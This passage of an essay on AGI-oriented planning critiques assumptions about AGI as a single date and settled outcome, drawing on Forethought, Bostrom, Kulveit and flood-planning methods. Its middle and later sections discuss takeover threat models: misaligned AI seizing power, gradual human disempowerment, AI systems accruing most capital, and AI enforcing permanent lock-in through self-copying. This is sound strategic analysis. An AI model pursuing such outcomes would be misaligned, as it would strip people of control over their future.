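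Several studies in the series found a similar effect in different settings, but the same team ran them all, and in most of them people said what they would do in an imaginary situation. Tu thinks people sort time in this way only when they feel short of it, according to Chicago Booth's *How to get started on that tricky task*.

A boundary can also prompt people to act after it has passed. In 2014 Hengchen Dai, Katherine Milkman and Jason Riis described a "fresh start effect", in which people pursue their goals more often at the start of a new week, month or year. They looked at web searches for "diet", gym visits and public commitments to goals. These records can't show whether the new period itself was the cause, since people may have practical reasons to begin on a Monday. *Put Your Imperfections Behind You* (Milkman, 2015) describes a laboratory study that tested the idea more directly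 and linked the start of new goals to dates that signal a new period.

None of these experiments tested AGI. Their boundaries were days or months away, participants knew the dates, and the world was much the same before and after them. AGI has no known date, and people care about it because they expect it to change the world. A funder who avoids projects that pay off after AGI may just be responding to that expectation. But if the line also has an effect like the one in the beach-trip study, the funder might give a slow project less attention than its estimated value justifies.

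A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers would give two groups of grantmakers the same projects, with the same benefits and chance of success in each year. One group's timeline would show only the years, and the other's would also have a line marked "AGI". If the second group chose more of the quick projects, the difference would be due to the line, because the chances of success would already reflect everything the grantmakers needed to know about AI.

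## Treating the years before AGI as normal

The third assumption behind binary time, used in the formula for comparing projects A and B, is that until the transition each project will bring the same benefit as it would in a world much like today's. This assumption can mislead a charity even if its date for AGI is right. Suppose a charity trains farm inspectors and correctly expects AGI in twelve years. Long before then, cameras and ordinary image-recognition software might make human inspectors unnecessary, or a government elected by unemployed farm workers might abolish inspection.

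Lizka Vaintrob, who works on AI strategy, thinks that discussions of AI risk often assume "present reality + AGI", in which AGI arrives in a world that earlier AI hasn't really changed. If that assumption is wrong, much of today's preparation could be nearly worthless. Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut make the full case in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They ask which big change AI will bring first. It might speed up medical research, put large numbers of people out of work, centralise control of armies, or make strategic forecasts as routine as weather forecasts. Each of these could change who holds power, what tools people have and how they make decisions, so the best way to prepare for AGI depends partly on what happens before it.

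### Three paths to AGI

The article compares three hypothetical paths. In one, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly has to deal with superintelligence.

In a "turbocharged economy", which comes before an intelligence explosion, AI takes on larger and larger tasks across many industries. Some people become extremely rich and many others lose their jobs. Research speeds up but still needs people, who learn by trial and error how to handle AI agents of roughly human ability.

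On the "epistemics first" path, AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background of platforms they already use and increasingly determines what they see and trust.

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with similar institutions making the main decisions | Ways to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
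| Turbocharged economy | AI is a much bigger political issue, and different groups may be in power | Good uses for huge amounts of AI labour, and plans for governments that can't keep up |
| Epistemics first | People who use the right AI understand their situation far better than anyone can today | Ambitious coordination, and protection against AI that misleads its users |

Suppose a group is drafting a treaty under which the leading countries would slow AI development at a dangerous moment. On the silent path, today's governments would have to sign it with little warning, so the group should have a short text ready and know the relevant officials. In a turbocharged economy, voters might demand such a treaty, but those officials might be out of office and their successors unable to make companies comply. On the epistemics-first path, AI might help countries find terms for a much more ambitious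 treaty, or it might mislead the negotiators. If the group had prepared only for the silent path, its treaty might be too modest and its contacts might no longer have influence.

Forethought suggests that people may be able to change the order of events. The silent path looks unusually dangerous because people would face superintelligence without tools that earlier AI could have given them, so developing those tools sooner might help. Forethought also argues that people today may have more influence over the first changes than over later ones, which others can work on when the time comes.

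The new tools could also be dangerous. A reader of Vaintrob's summary pointed out that an authoritarian government with first access to superior strategic advice might use it to keep power permanently, without the public finding out. Vaintrob agreed that it matters who gets access.

### The case for expecting a normal world

Forethought describes an exclusive focus on AGI as an implicit bet on something close to the silent path, and gives two reasons someone might make that bet. First, progress might be so fast that AGI arrives before weaker AI can change much. Second, the same effort might do more good on the silent path, because the stakes would be extremely high, few others would be working on the problem, and the situation beforehand would be fairly predictable.

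On speed, Forethought answers that AI already seems close to being able to power important changes, and that large jumps in technology are rare. Adoption can also be sudden once a product becomes reliable or cheap enough. A newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that smartphones, navigation apps and automated translation all went from niche to very widespread in less than a decade.

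These are good reasons to expect that AI capable of changing the world will exist before AGI, but they don't show that people will have time to use it. If AGI were two years away, even adoption that took only a few years would be too slow. A timeline that short looks more serious than it did when Forethought published the article, given METR's later estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up.

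A month after the article, Forethought largely conceded this point in a research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects the world to look fairly similar to today's when transformative AI arrives, with limited AI adoption outside software. If it takes until 2035, AI at the current level or better will have had about a decade to spread. The third assumption is therefore fairly reasonable for someone who expects AGI very soon, but much less so for someone who expects it in 2050. It is most likely to mislead people who think AGI is decades away and conclude that they can carry on as usual until then.

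Forethought's reply about leverage is less convincing. Forethought argues that the other paths also offer good opportunities and that proposals for the silent path often seem underwhelming, though it admits that the second judgement is subjective. But preparing for the silent path can be right even if that path is unlikely. Suppose it has a 20% chance, the other two paths have 40% each, and preparation for one path is useless on the others. Preparing for the silent path is then the best choice if it would do more than twice as much good there as the same resources would do on either of the other paths. If a single kind of preparation suited both of the others, the silent path work would have to do more than four times as much good.

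The research note estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if this happens by 2027, mainly because the earlier date carries a greater risk of extreme concentration of power. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone trying to prevent an AI takeover should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as they could with the later date. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that some people should prepare for automation by 2027 and others for a later date.

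### How normal 2026 was

Specialists still disagreed in late 2026 about whether AGI had arrived, but some aspects of the world were already far from normal. About a billion people were using chatbots at least weekly by the end of 2025, according to Forethought. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI was heavily involved in most of Google's code changes.

AI's effects on GDP and employment were still small, however. A university that designed a five-year course for mathematicians or programmers in 2024 may already need to redesign it, while one that trains nurses can probably keep its course much the same. So whether the years before AGI are "normal" depends on the project. A charity can list the conditions its work relies on, such as a supply of jobs or a working government ministry, and ask which of them AI is already changing.

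Expectations about AI can also change the world before the technology does. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause even a sound bank to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause by anticipating a technological one. The signs so far are modest, such as hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. But protest, panic or an arms race could make the years before AGI turbulent even if technical progress is slower than expected.

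### Leaving problems for advanced AI

If the world will stay normal until AI becomes far more capable than people, it may seem sensible to leave difficult problems for AI to solve, an approach known as deferral or "punting". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) gives the argument for it. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, meaning its goals conflict badly with what people want, it will take over and other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, it can solve those problems for us. On this argument, alignment is the only problem people need to work on now.

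They accept this reasoning for some problems but not for others.

| Problem | Can it wait? |
|---|---|
| Searching by hand for new drugs | Mostly, if AI will soon do it much faster |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly, because it will probably come late in an intelligence explosion |
| People using AI to seize power | No, because they could succeed before superintelligence exists and then control it |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | No, because countries are setting norms now that could affect how many drones they build later |
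| Who will be in charge when superintelligence arrives | No, because political terms usually last years and leaders are slow to replace |
| Power-sharing between the United States and China | No, because the winner of a race would no longer have a reason to share |

Power-sharing is the clearest example of an opportunity that can close. A government might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so two countries could both gain by agreeing in advance to share. Once one country had won, even the wisest AI adviser could not restore the uncertainty that had made the deal attractive to both.

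Help from AI may also fail to reach the people who need it. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Leaders may ignore AI advice they dislike, as they already do with advice from human experts. Governments therefore need to approve secure systems and train staff to use them before a crisis comes, even if AI will eventually solve the problem.

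Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar want to defer more. In *Which questions can't we punt?*, they argue that AI strategy researchers should concentrate on the period before AI makes their field about a hundred times more productive. They guess this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. They would even postpone most questions about aligning superintelligent AI unless there was a specific reason to answer them early, whereas the usual argument for deferral treats alignment as the one problem that can't wait. They still want work on making earlier systems safe enough to trust with harder problems.

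Suppose that one unit of research on a question will happen anyway, and a funder can pay for a second. If AI later adds a hundred units before anyone needs the answer, the second unit increases the total by about 1%. If AI's help comes too late, the second unit doubles the total. If every doubling of research is equally valuable and there is a 20% chance that the help comes too late, about 95% of the funder's expected benefit comes from that 20% chance. The funder should therefore design the work for a world in which people have to decide without much help from AI. That might mean a short guide for ministers rather than an elaborate theory that AI could develop later.

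Space policy shows how much deferral depends on predictions about politics. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Vaintrob and her colleagues expect the important decisions, such as how to divide up galaxies, to come after AI can offer much better advice. Both could be right if the early agreements don't last. The existing one may have lasted because nobody has had much reason to break it, and that would change if mining asteroids became cheap. Early work on space policy therefore looks less valuable, though a modest effort to avoid a bad precedent still seems worthwhile.

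People may also be able to change when help arrives. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) considers pausing frontier AI until people know how to solve post-alignment problems, or first developing human-level "assistant" AI to work on them. In either case, a problem that could not safely wait under current plans might be able to wait.

### Losing influence without a takeover

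People might also miss the moment to act because no single event marks it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose influence even if AI improved steadily and AI systems never coordinated to seize power.

Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Ideas that left their followers unable to work or survive have tended to die out. These pressures weaken as AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people. A company that keeps human staff may lose out to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, including arguments for handing over more decisions. Each change makes the others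 easier, so people could lose control even if each decision seemed sensible to whoever made it.

Competition could push people to hand their judgment to AI before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper columnist lets an assistant choose the arguments as well as the wording, and publishes five times as much. Rivals might have to do the same, and newspapers could come to publish, under human names, opinions that few of their writers had really formed.

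Tom Davidson makes the main objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if people no longer earned wages, some would own the companies and machines, and they could use AI to invest the income. Governments could also tax whatever AI earned. People would still have a large influence on culture as consumers. And if AI were aligned, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask it for honest warnings and cooperate to stay in control. Davidson therefore finds the scenario convincing mainly when AI is misaligned or when power ends up with a small group of people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

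This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it offers little comfort to most people. In a town of a hundred people where five own all the machines, all the income could still go to humans while the other ninety-five received none. Davidson accepts that this could happen through ordinary competition, without anyone trying to seize power.

Ownership may not guarantee control either. British officials collect customs duties in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how the government spends them. The comparison has limits, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious at the time.

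Davidson also thinks people could mostly leave this problem until it appears, because a gradual change would give them time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" may still mean only a few years. People could also lose the means to respond while they were still learning about the problem. A union that waited for proof that AI was replacing its members might find that employers no longer cared about a strike.

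Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of the resistance that a slide into disempowerment would provoke. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China because their laws and welfare systems differ, so there may be no single worldwide slide.

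The point about countries is persuasive, but the historical examples are less reassuring. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a revolt. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would change that. When Hollywood writers struck in 2023 and demanded limits on AI, studios still needed them to write scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, workers will have the most bargaining power while AI is still a poor substitute for them, which could be years before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

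## Treating the world after AGI as one settled outcome

The fourth assumption behind binary time is that the world after AGI will be one settled state, which planners can aim for or dismiss as a whole. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a version of this assumption explicitly and assigns numbers to it, so readers can change the numbers and see which conclusions still hold.

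### One launch and one aftermath

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting for safer AI also leads to deaths. His paper considers only the interests of people alive now, and he says an overall judgement would have to include other factors.

The simplest version of the model uses three numbers. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The third number is the risk that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching lengthens the average remaining life if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

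A second version lets people wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous.

best wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m* before the launch (1/40) and *n* after a successful one (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

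Suppose *p* is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The best wait is then 9.4 years. Launching today would give the average person 700 years, or half of 1,400. Waiting 9.4 years would raise that average to roughly 910 years, because the risk would fall to about 19%, even though 21% of today's population would die in the meantime. With any further delay, ordinary deaths would reduce the average by more than the added safety would raise it.

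The model reduces everything after a successful launch to a single constant, *n*. Suppose the new world has a danger of its own, such as war between states with superintelligent weapons, that adds 1% to everyone's yearly chance of dying. The middle column below gives the waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column gives the waits recalculated with this danger included.

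| Risk if launched today | Best wait in Bostrom's model | Best wait with the extra danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 14.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.9 years |

The extra danger also lowers the limit in the simplest version from 97% to 57%, because it cuts life expectancy after the launch from 1,400 years to 93. The 1% figure is invented, and Bostrom expects aligned superintelligence to make the world safer. But this fairly small change in what happens after the launch adds five years to the wait in every row.

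Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no specific moment of launch, and thinks the reasoning should carry over to a more gradual process. The basic trade-off does, since people die while they wait for safer AI even if it arrives gradually. The 97% limit and the exact waits depend much more on a single date, because Bostrom calculates them as if people take all the risk and receive all the benefit on one day. If weaker AI cured most diseases of old age first, people would have less reason to hurry. In one of Bostrom's variations, AGI is ready to deploy and carries a 50% risk. If the ordinary death rate falls sharply before the launch, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3.

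The most elaborate version has no fixed launch date. Developers test the system as they make it safer, then launch it or keep working depending on the results. Testing shortens the average wait before launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 3.9 to about 5 in another.

An average also doesn't show who gains. By the same formula, if a launch today carried a 50% risk, someone with ten years to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left almost thirteen years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

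Another footnote lets the risk be read as the share of the population that dies. Under the simplest version, a launch would then be justified even if it killed 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each, because that averages 42 years per person across all 100. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

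### Near-worthless or near-best

Bostrom's launch either kills everyone or succeeds completely. Many people who care about the very long term think about the future similarly, partly because of "Maxipok", a rule that Bostrom proposed years earlier. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophes include extinction, a totalitarian world government that never falls, and a misaligned AI that keeps a few humans alive much as people keep giant pandas.

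*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by Forethought, argues against Maxipok with the following example. Advanced bioweapons give terrorists a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the chance of catastrophe counts.

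Forethought splits the effect of any action into a change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe and a change in how good the future is if people avoid it. In the example, the first is worth +1 and the second −5. People can safely ignore the second only if it is always tiny. That would be true under a premise Forethought calls Dichotomy, which holds that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing people do can move it in between.

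One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually work out what is best and do it. Forethought gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. Great wealth wouldn't necessarily help. People who had bought everything they wanted for themselves might spend the rest on moral causes, but they could choose bad ones, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

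Another argument is that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people might already be about as good as a future can get, in which case most futures without a catastrophe would come close to the limit. But the limit would have to be low enough for most futures to approach it, yet high enough that the present world does not. Badness, moreover, seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems far worse, so futures could still vary enormously in how bad they are.

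The last argument is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times as good as almost any other likely use, so a civilisation that misses it achieves almost nothing. Forethought finds the evidence inconclusive. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which hints at very large differences among the most intense experiences. But perceived brightness and loudness rise much more slowly than the physical signal, and pleasure may follow the same pattern.

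Even if the best use of resources is far better than the rest, several groups might share the future. If one group controlled 30% of all resources and used them in the best way, while the others produced almost nothing of value, the future would have about 30% of its possible value. This is Forethought's most convincing point, because it requires only disagreement and some division of power, both of which exist now. Someone who expects a single permanent winner, as Dupuis does, could reject it. But a single winner doesn't produce two clusters of outcomes either, since the value of the future would depend on what the winner wanted.

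Forethought adds that people should be unsure about Dichotomy, and that averaging a two-cluster forecast with a more spread-out one gives a spread-out forecast. It admits this argument is too quick, because if the best futures would be far better in a world where Dichotomy is true, that possibility could dominate the average even if it is unlikely.

Priorities depend heavily on which view is right. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the best possible future is worth 100. A funder can either reduce the chance of catastrophe to 19% or close a sixtieth of the gap in value between the future people can expect without a catastrophe and the best possible one.

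| Value of the future without a catastrophe | Gain from reducing catastrophe by one point | Gain from closing a sixtieth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 98, as Dichotomy implies | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 40, if outcomes are spread out | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Under Dichotomy, preventing catastrophe is more than thirty times as valuable as improving the future that follows if catastrophe is avoided. If the average future without a catastrophe is worth only 40, improving it is twice as valuable as preventing catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and closing a sixtieth of the gap may be much harder than reducing the risk of catastrophe by a point. People also agree more about whether extinction would be bad than about which values should guide a civilisation.

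Forethought still wants people to reduce existential risk, but also to work on other decisions that could have lasting effects. These include who holds power when AGI arrives, what rights digital beings have, and how countries divide up space. Where nobody knows the right answer, it may be better to keep the decision open. Governments could write treaties that expire unless renewed, or temporarily ban claims to resources beyond Earth.

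### Whether the transition fixes what follows

All of this assumes that today's decisions will still matter in the far future. If the effects of everything short of extinction eventually disappeared, improving institutions now would make no lasting difference. Maxipok would not follow either, because the only goal left would be to keep some civilisation descended from Earth alive, and a civilisation of misaligned AI systems would meet that goal.

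*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2022) opens with a passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit thought that what people do now is unusually important. But he was describing a period of several centuries, so even if he was right, the hinge need not be the arrival of AGI.

In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) assessed six definitions of the term from philosophers, futurists and activists, and proposed their own. They asked whether each definition centred on human agency, helped people make decisions, and had implications for how to use resources. None of the six fully met all three criteria.

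A period can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The asteroid that helped wipe out the dinosaurs shaped much of later life on Earth, but no one chose it. A general may face a choice that will decide a war without knowing which option is better. A period can also be full of momentous choices that an extra million dollars would not improve. The arrival of AGI might be pivotal in the way the asteroid was if competition drove development too fast for anyone to steer.

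In an earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill defined one time as more influential than another if someone who cares about the long term would rather give an extra unit of resources to people working directly on long-term problems at that time. This matters for deciding whether to spend money now or invest it for later. MacAskill concluded that the present is not the most influential time. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replied that the definition contains unresolved ambiguities, and criticised both of MacAskill's main arguments. Roussos and colleagues think people can justify urgent action on existential risks without settling which time is most influential, and would do better to examine particular risks and decisions. That seems right for most planners, since someone trying to prevent a war this decade doesn't need to show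 that no later decade will matter more.

The best reason to think that AGI will settle what comes after it is lock-in, which Forethought defines as entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Human regimes often end because rulers die, successors disagree or officials change their minds. An AI system could avoid these problems by copying itself exactly, storing backups in many places, and checking itself against the original to make sure its goals had not drifted. Whoever gave such a system a constitution to enforce might keep it in force indefinitely. Space settlement could also lead to lock-in, because the distances between stars may make a star system so easy to defend that whoever claims it first can keep it. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

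Permanence is hard to achieve, however. A regime with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting about 690 years, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Its yearly chance of ending would have to average about 1 in 1.4 million for it to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Backups protect against forgetting and drift, but they may not protect against a rival or a situation that the constitution's writers never imagined, in which two faithful copies might apply the same words differently.

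More familiar kinds of lock-in are narrower. Jedlička distinguishes path dependence, in which past events shape later ones, from lock-in, in which a particular choice becomes hard to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over the width of their tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the QWERTY keyboard, which had been the most widely used layout for nearly 140 years. The paper calls a change "practically irreversible" if no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it at the time, so a later group might still be able to.

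The track gauge lasted while almost everything around it changed. It did not determine who would own the railways or whether people would later prefer cars. AGI could likewise lock in the division of space, for example, and leave law and culture open to change. If different groups kept their territories for ever, there would still be many kinds of society.

The point of no return could also come decades before AGI. Forethought imagines a dictator who seizes power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and has AGI before those twenty years end.

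### Capital after AGI

Anyone who writes off the world after AGI assumes that nothing people have now will carry over. People who argue about wealth often make the opposite mistake, assuming that AI will transform production but leave ownership much as it is.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues against the claim that money won't matter once AGI exists. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money. At present, owners of capital need workers, and money alone often fails to attract the best ones, which the paper illustrates by contrasting the rocket companies Blue Origin and SpaceX. If AI could replace workers, owners could simply buy the results they wanted.

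Rudolf worries less about inequality than about people losing influence once nobody needs their work, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Those who already hold power would also become more effective and harder to displace. A passage in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which everyone important owes their position to something that happened before AGI ("oh, my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI"), which would lock in social rank even without a dictator.

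Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. If the computing power needed for an hour of legal work could earn $3 elsewhere, a lawyer's hourly wage would move towards $3.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow without limit unless redistribution or a shock interrupts it. They think he was probably wrong about the past, because a rich family that kept buying hammers would eventually run short of people to use them. Full automation would remove that limit. If two families started with equal fortunes, and one fortune grew by 5% a year and the other by 3%, the first would be about seven times as large after a century and 47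 times after two. Trammell and Patel expect the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up controlling the galaxies.

Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks economists change the numbers in their models but not the structure. Kulveit's February 2026 post, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, grants that this approach mostly worked for earlier technologies. Even instant worldwide communication changed society less than technologists had predicted. But Kulveit expects the approach to fail for AGI, and considers most economic modelling of the world after AGI irrelevant or misleading. An economist who commented on the post largely agreed, and blamed academic publishing, where reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and small changes to established ones are much easier to publish.

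Kulveit also describes "cope levels" through which people retreat. They first believe that their labour will always be valuable, and when they give that up, they believe that their shares in AI companies will always be valuable. Mowshowitz quotes this in *Dos Capital* and adds a dilemma about property. If AI systems can't own anything, it becomes very difficult for them to do business. If they can, they may end up with nearly all the capital even if everyone respects humans' property rights.

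This could happen slowly and legally, with no change in the rules of ownership. Suppose AI systems own 0.1% of the world's capital and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while human holdings grow by 10%. The AI systems would own half of the world's capital after about 79 years. Humans would be about 1,900 times richer than at the start, so they might not complain, but from then on they would own a shrinking minority of it.

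Guive Assadi gives a reason to expect those rules to last. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) presents property rights as a stable way for people to coordinate, and Mowshowitz notes that Assadi would extend these rights to AI systems to give the systems a stake in the legal system. An AI that relied on the courts to protect its own property would have a reason not to weaken the courts by seizing someone else's. Kulveit's general complaint doesn't refute this argument for continuity, but the argument would apply less well to an AI strong enough to protect its property without courts.

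Proposals for sharing the wealth can also assume that too much stays the same after AGI. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classify the main ways to redistribute the gains from AGI and explicitly set aside how the state would raise the money. This is a sensible way to compare policies, but it leaves open whether governments would still be willing and able to tax the owners of AI.

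Rudolf's claim that capital will matter more after AGI is therefore easier to defend than the claim that its present owners will keep it. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* illustrates the difference with the French Revolution, in which revolutionaries took the nobles' property by force. It also describes a hypothetical, quieter version, in which a few nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lose their wealth by due process. Land remains valuable in both cases, but the nobles who lost it no longer benefit from it. A commenter on Rudolf's essay similarly explained that people who say money won't matter after AGI often mean only that saving now to spend afterwards is a bad strategy.

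## Planning with several thresholds instead of one

Someone who rejects all four assumptions still has to decide when to act, and a single simple line has advantages. Many people can use the same line without consulting each other. It is also hard to shift gradually. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies in a war would find it easier to keep to "no gas" than to "some gas", because any limited use raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances. A numerical limit, by contrast, more than doubles after fifteen steps if rivals let each other exceed it by 5% at a time. Finally, anyone who has promised to stop at a line must either stop or visibly break the promise.

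These advantages matter most when several parties have to act together. Suppose some AI companies have agreed to pause once AI becomes too dangerous, and the pause works only if all of them stop. If each company relies on its own judgement, it has an 80% chance of stopping in time. If they agree on a simple public threshold, each has a 95% chance of obeying it, but there is a 30% chance that they have set it too late to help.

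| Companies that must stop | Chance of success with judgement | Chance of success with a simple line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 64% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |

A company acting alone should use its judgement, but five companies do better with the line even though it is often wrong. These numbers are invented and assume the companies decide independently. A charity choosing which projects to fund is usually closer to the first row, because it doesn't need anyone else to agree and so gains little from using the same line as everyone else.

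People also have to be able to tell where the line is. Toner's "fuzzy cloud" and the failed Microsoft clause suggest that they can't with AGI, so it has the inaccuracy of a simple line without helping people coordinate much. A calendar date or an amount of computing power would be easier to coordinate on.

### How flood planners avoid choosing a date

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for planning when nobody knows how fast conditions will change. Planners decide broadly what they want, commit to a few actions now, and agree on how they will choose later ones.

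Planners start with an objective, such as keeping a city's yearly risk of flooding below a certain level. They list the actions that could achieve it and work out the conditions under which each would no longer be enough. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) calls this point an "adaptation tipping point". A sea wall might reach its tipping point after 60 cm of sea-level rise, whether that takes fifty years or a hundred. The planners then draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, on which each line ends at a tipping point and they have to switch to another line before reaching it. They choose first actions that keep good later options open, and decide which signals to monitor so that they know when to switch.

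The best-known example is the plan for the Thames. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, is part of a system of defences that protects more than 1.4 million people and £321 billion worth of homes, according to Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. Engineers designed the Barrier to last 60 years, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. A major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years, so planners can't wait until the water has nearly reached the top.

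The British government approved the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan assumes 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). For now, the agency and its partners maintain the existing walls and gates, which is enough as long as these meet the required standard of protection. Later they will have to raise the walls upstream, and eventually upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier. A higher sea would also make the Barrier close more often, leaving less time for maintenance, so Brand and Haigh helped build a tool that projects the number of closures each year.

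The plan has ten indicators of change. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, planners monitor wildlife habitat, the condition of the defences, and the number of people, homes and businesses in the area. They also follow updates to climate science. They review the evidence every five years and update the plan every ten.

For each key indicator, planners work out a "decision point", the latest moment at which they can safely commit to the next action. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) describes how they calculate it from the indicator's expected rate of change, the threshold at which they will need the new flood defence, and the time needed to build it. Suppose a flood wall protects against up to 60 cm of sea-level rise and takes 25 years to replace. If the sea rises by 6 mm a year, it will rise 15 cm during the work, so planners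 have to commit to replacing the wall by the time the sea has risen 45 cm. If it rises by 12 mm a year, they have to commit at 30 cm. In practice, they would allow a margin for error.

Planners need to forecast how fast the sea will rise only for the 25 years that the work takes, and they can correct the forecast as new measurements come in. They don't have to predict the year in which the rise will reach 60 cm.

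### When change outruns the lead time

The method fails if conditions change faster than people can respond. Suppose the sea has risen 35 cm at 6 mm a year, so planners think they have almost 17 years before they must commit to a new wall. Then the rate doubles. The remaining 25 cm will now take about 21 years, so the wall will be four years late even if they start at once.

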